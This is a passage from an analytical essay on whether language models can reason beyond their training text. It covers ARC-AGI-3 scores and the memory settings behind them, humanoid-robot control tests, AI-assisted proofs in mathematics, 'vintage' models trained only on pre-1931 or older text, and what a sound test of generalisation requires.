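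ARC Prize published the May figure in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the July figures on its results page, and the September figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz reports the November scores on the standard set-up, and Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the special set-up for its perfect score. The results page also lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably with similar features from Anthropic.

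The two columns differ in what the model can keep from one move to the next. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model writes. OpenAI's version also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off. In July the standard set-up discarded GPT-5.6's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. With both memory features on, the same model scored about three times as high, according to the title of OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*.

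With GPT-6 Astra's reasoning setting at "none", the memory features also raised its score from 35.2% on the standard set-up to 96.7%. Its best score on the standard set-up, at the highest reasoning setting, was 62.7%. So a low score on ARC-AGI-3 may come from poor memory between moves, although the test is meant to measure how well a model copes with unfamiliar rules.

Perception is another possible cause. *DiG-bench* (2026), which tests discovery in games, includes five ARC-like games adapted to rely less on vision and spatial reasoning. People's advantage in the number of steps did not reappear in these games. The same study ran some games with and without the rules in the prompt. If a model fails even with the rules, discovering them can't be its only problem.

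### What the rise says about earlier failures

The ARC Prize Foundation argued in its April 2026 paper that a model's reasoning depends on its knowledge of a domain, and that such models "remain bound to task-specific training". The launch scores fitted that view, but within five months GPT-6 Astra was completing almost all the private games. The foundation also expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even when they succeeded, but with the memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

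The low scores in March were accurate, but they don't show that training on text prediction rules out success at such games, because developers pretrain the later models on text prediction too. A few months of work on training and software could change whatever held back the March models. This argument doesn't cover base models, however. According to the foundation's paper, the newest base models still did badly on the first and simplest ARC test.

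The claim about task-specific training is harder to refute. A developer could generate thousands of games in the same style and train a model on them. The foundation suspected something similar with its earlier puzzles, after Gemini 3 used the correct number codes for their colours without being told them. It tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by giving the private games different mechanics from the 25 public ones, but outsiders can't check what the developers trained on.

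Some evidence suggests that a system can succeed without training on the games it is tested on. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 75.56% on a public contest leaderboard with an open-weight model on a single graphics card. The system records confirmed rules and failed hypotheses in files as it plays, and it never trains on the test games. But Frieder designed it for this contest, so some of its competence may come from its designer.

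The foundation had already found that such help can fail to transfer from one game to another. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% when researchers gave it a hand-built system of tools and instructions, but in another it scored 0% with or without the system. In *Schema* (2026), Claude Fable 5 writes programs that model each game's rules. It finished all 25 public games with 57% of the actions that people needed, but this result also may not carry over to other games, because the public games are easier and anyone can study them in advance.

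Scores on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, are also a poor guide to scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-2 consists of static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on it, and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, they scored 72.44% and 2.55% respectively. Memory features may account for some of that gap, but it is still a reason not to treat solving unfamiliar problems as a single skill.

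In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the model impressive and said the key question was how robustly it could build models of new environments. We can't tell from ARC-AGI-3, because its games are deterministic and have fixed goals. A model that learns the rules of a puzzle from 50 moves may do much worse in a workplace where the same action has different effects on different days.

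### Controlling a robot

Physical control is a less obvious extension of text prediction. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general language models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two hands and a camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted ten new episodes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

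GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks (walking to a goal, playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart), but in only 21 of the 60 episodes of the other six. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 episodes.

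The piano, abacus and chess tasks combine reasoning that is common in text with a short series of precise movements. The laundry task requires handling soft objects whose shape keeps changing, which people rarely describe. This difference would explain the pattern, but so would the mechanical difficulty of laundry, and the test doesn't show which explanation is right.

The results also depend on how much of the control the language model does itself. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (*Claude plays robotics*, 2026) tested earlier models at Anthropic on the same type of humanoid. When the models controlled its joints directly, none ever got it to stand up from the floor. Models did much better on other robots when a separately trained network handled balance and the language model only steered. A perfect score for walking is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which parts of the movement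 existing software handled.

Berman and colleagues took more care than most to include an unfamiliar problem. They tested models on balancing a pendulum, a standard exercise that appears often in training corpora, and on TwinFlipper, a game they invented in which flippers keep a ball in the air. On the tasks with a natural end, including these two, newer Claude models were mostly no better than older ones at the first attempt but improved much more over later attempts, so a test that allowed only one attempt would have missed most of the progress between generations.

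Progress since then has been quick. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general language models hold the top two places in a robot-control index, ahead of systems designed for robots. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system could do in at least four out of five attempts rose from 25% in August to 43% in November. Most tasks with real robots remain unsolved.

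### New mathematics

The proof of an open conjecture can't leak into a training corpus the way test questions can, because nobody has written it yet. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to the Understanding AI article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Claude found the proof with Alpöge's guidance. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

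A month earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT with $n$ variables grows at least as fast as $2^{\delta n}$, for some fixed $\delta$ above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on up to three variables each. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$. An internal Claude model found the core of the method with no human input.

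One reading is that these systems reason well beyond their training text. The refutation is the better example because many papers in the training text had assumed the hypothesis in order to show that other problems are hard. A model that followed most of its sources would have assumed it too. The machine checks also rule out the possibility that the proofs only look convincing.

On the other reading, the answers were new but came from a familiar domain. Mathematicians have written about the Riemann hypothesis for over 160 years, and the corpus contains a huge number of definitions, lemmas and worked proofs. A new proof can consist largely of familiar kinds of step in a new order, and Liang and colleagues' theorem on written-out reasoning allows success in that case. Mathematics is also easy to check, which helps developers train models and lets a system try thousands of approaches and discard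 the failures. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the refutation, so existing methods were enough to reach the result once somebody knew which approach to try.

Famous successes don't reveal how often models fail, but a release from OpenAI gives a rough idea. In October, the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The 372 are about 9% of that total, which is remarkable for research problems but leaves about 91% with no reported progress.

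Both readings are largely right. The proofs show that language models, with the further training they now receive, can do more than reproduce answers from their corpus. They are much weaker evidence about domains where the individual steps are unfamiliar or nobody can check the result. Testing models on a newly invented mathematical structure, which would have no literature but could use the same proof checker, would help separate the effect of unfamiliar steps from the effect of uncheckable results.

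### Models trained only on old text

Outsiders can only guess whether an idea was in a frontier model's training data. A few groups have avoided this problem by training models from scratch on text written before a certain year. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has about 7 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. The Ranke-4B models have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). *Wieszcz-XIX* itself covers Polish before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) covers classical Chinese.

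These "vintage" models isolate the effect of the corpus much better than any frontier model does. If the dates are right, the talkie corpus cannot contain any description of DNA's double helix, which dates from 1953, not even a paraphrased or translated one. Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 isn't equivalent, since its parameters still reflect later text. *Lüshi-1840* cites an argument that neither prompting nor fine-tuning removes such anachronisms. Researchers can also use models with different cutoffs to vary how far an idea is from the training data. One Ranke model's cutoff is 12 years before quantum mechanics, which dates from 1925, and another's is after it.

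So far the published measurements mostly concern prediction. The talkie team measured how surprising their model found short descriptions of historical events. Surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off, according to a passage in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*. *A Language Model from 1913* gives the loss in bits per byte on text from before and after each model's cutoff:

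| Model | Cutoff | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 19% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 30% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 42% |

TimeCapsuleLLM has the smallest increase mainly because it predicts text from its own period so badly, so this result doesn't show that it handles later text best. Some of the increase may also arise because later text is harder for any model to predict, rather than because of missing ideas.

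*Lüshi-1840* therefore recommends reading such increases against a control model. Talkie has a good one, a modern twin with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation, which talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* lists for this purpose. The effect of the missing text is then approximately

$$(V_{\text{later}} - V_{\text{earlier}}) - (M_{\text{later}} - M_{\text{earlier}}),$$

where $V$ is the vintage model's loss and $M$ the modern one's. Suppose the vintage model's loss rises from 1.10 to 1.60 and the modern model's from 0.95 to 1.05. The later text is then 0.10 harder in itself, and the remaining 0.40 comes from the difference in training data.

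Even a corrected loss doesn't show whether a model could work out a later idea, because much of the error in predicting a report from 1957 comes from names and events that nobody could have derived. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a more demanding test, which The Free Press Journal describes in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Developers would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

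The year 1911 is a good choice for this test. By then Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein had also calculated that starlight passing the sun should bend by 0.83 seconds of arc, but general relativity predicts about twice that. A system would therefore get the right figure by deriving the theory, but not by repeating the most authoritative answer in its corpus.

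A success would be strong evidence that a model can go beyond its corpus, provided the prompt contained no hints. A failure by today's vintage models would be much weaker evidence that models can't. Talkie trained on 260 billion tokens, while the largest K2-Horizon model trained on almost 60 times as many in pretraining alone. There may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train a model as capable as current ones, so a researcher couldn't tell whether all text predictors would fail to arrive at general relativity or only small ones.

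Modern text can also leak into the training data. A scanned book from 1890 may have an introduction from 1960, and one misdated physics textbook could spoil the test. Post-training can also bring in modern ideas. The conversational version of talkie was trained to converse partly on etiquette manuals, but also through reinforcement learning with another language model as the judge. A modern judge may reward answers that fit modern ideas, so the base model is safer for this kind of experiment.

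### What a sound test needs

For a sound test, researchers need to know what is in the training data. They must be able to search the corpus or, better, choose it, as the vintage projects did by date. They could also choose it by subject, for example by training two otherwise identical models, one on a corpus that includes text about chess and one on the same corpus without that text. The difference between their scores on chess problems would show how much the chess text helped.

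The test also needs a familiar version that is equally difficult. Sharma and Chopra used the same problems in Python, but the unfamiliar version required a less convenient language. Difficulty is hard to match because researchers usually measure it by how well people do, and people are also more familiar with some domains than others. One partial solution is to test a model trained extensively on the unfamiliar version. If it does as well on that version as on the familiar one, the unfamiliar version isn't much harder in itself.

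A single unfamiliar version isn't enough, as these invented scores show:

| Version of the task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Python | 100% | 100% |
| Python with new keywords | 95% | 55% |
| The same, with some rules changed | 60% | 53% |
| A language with a new structure | 5% | 52% |

Both models average 65%. Model A does well as long as the task resembles Python, but its score drops sharply when it doesn't. Model B depends heavily on the familiar words but has some method that works without them. A researcher would choose model A after testing only new keywords, but model B after testing only the new structure. Neither test alone would be enough to predict how the models would do on a fifth version.

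Finally, researchers should measure effort as well as accuracy. A model can be equally accurate on common and rare versions of a task while using very different amounts of effort, as McCoy and colleagues' tests of o1 showed. ARC-AGI-3 measures effort, but it counts only moves in the game, not the reasoning between them. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game, plus $5 for each one they finished. The model needed less experience of each game than people did, but it cost around 20 times as much.

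A measure of effort should count failed attempts, practice episodes and human guidance. A finished mathematical proof doesn't show any of these. It looks the same whether the system found it on the first attempt or only once in 10,000 attempts. The difference matters when someone uses the system in a field with no proof checker to pick out the one good attempt.
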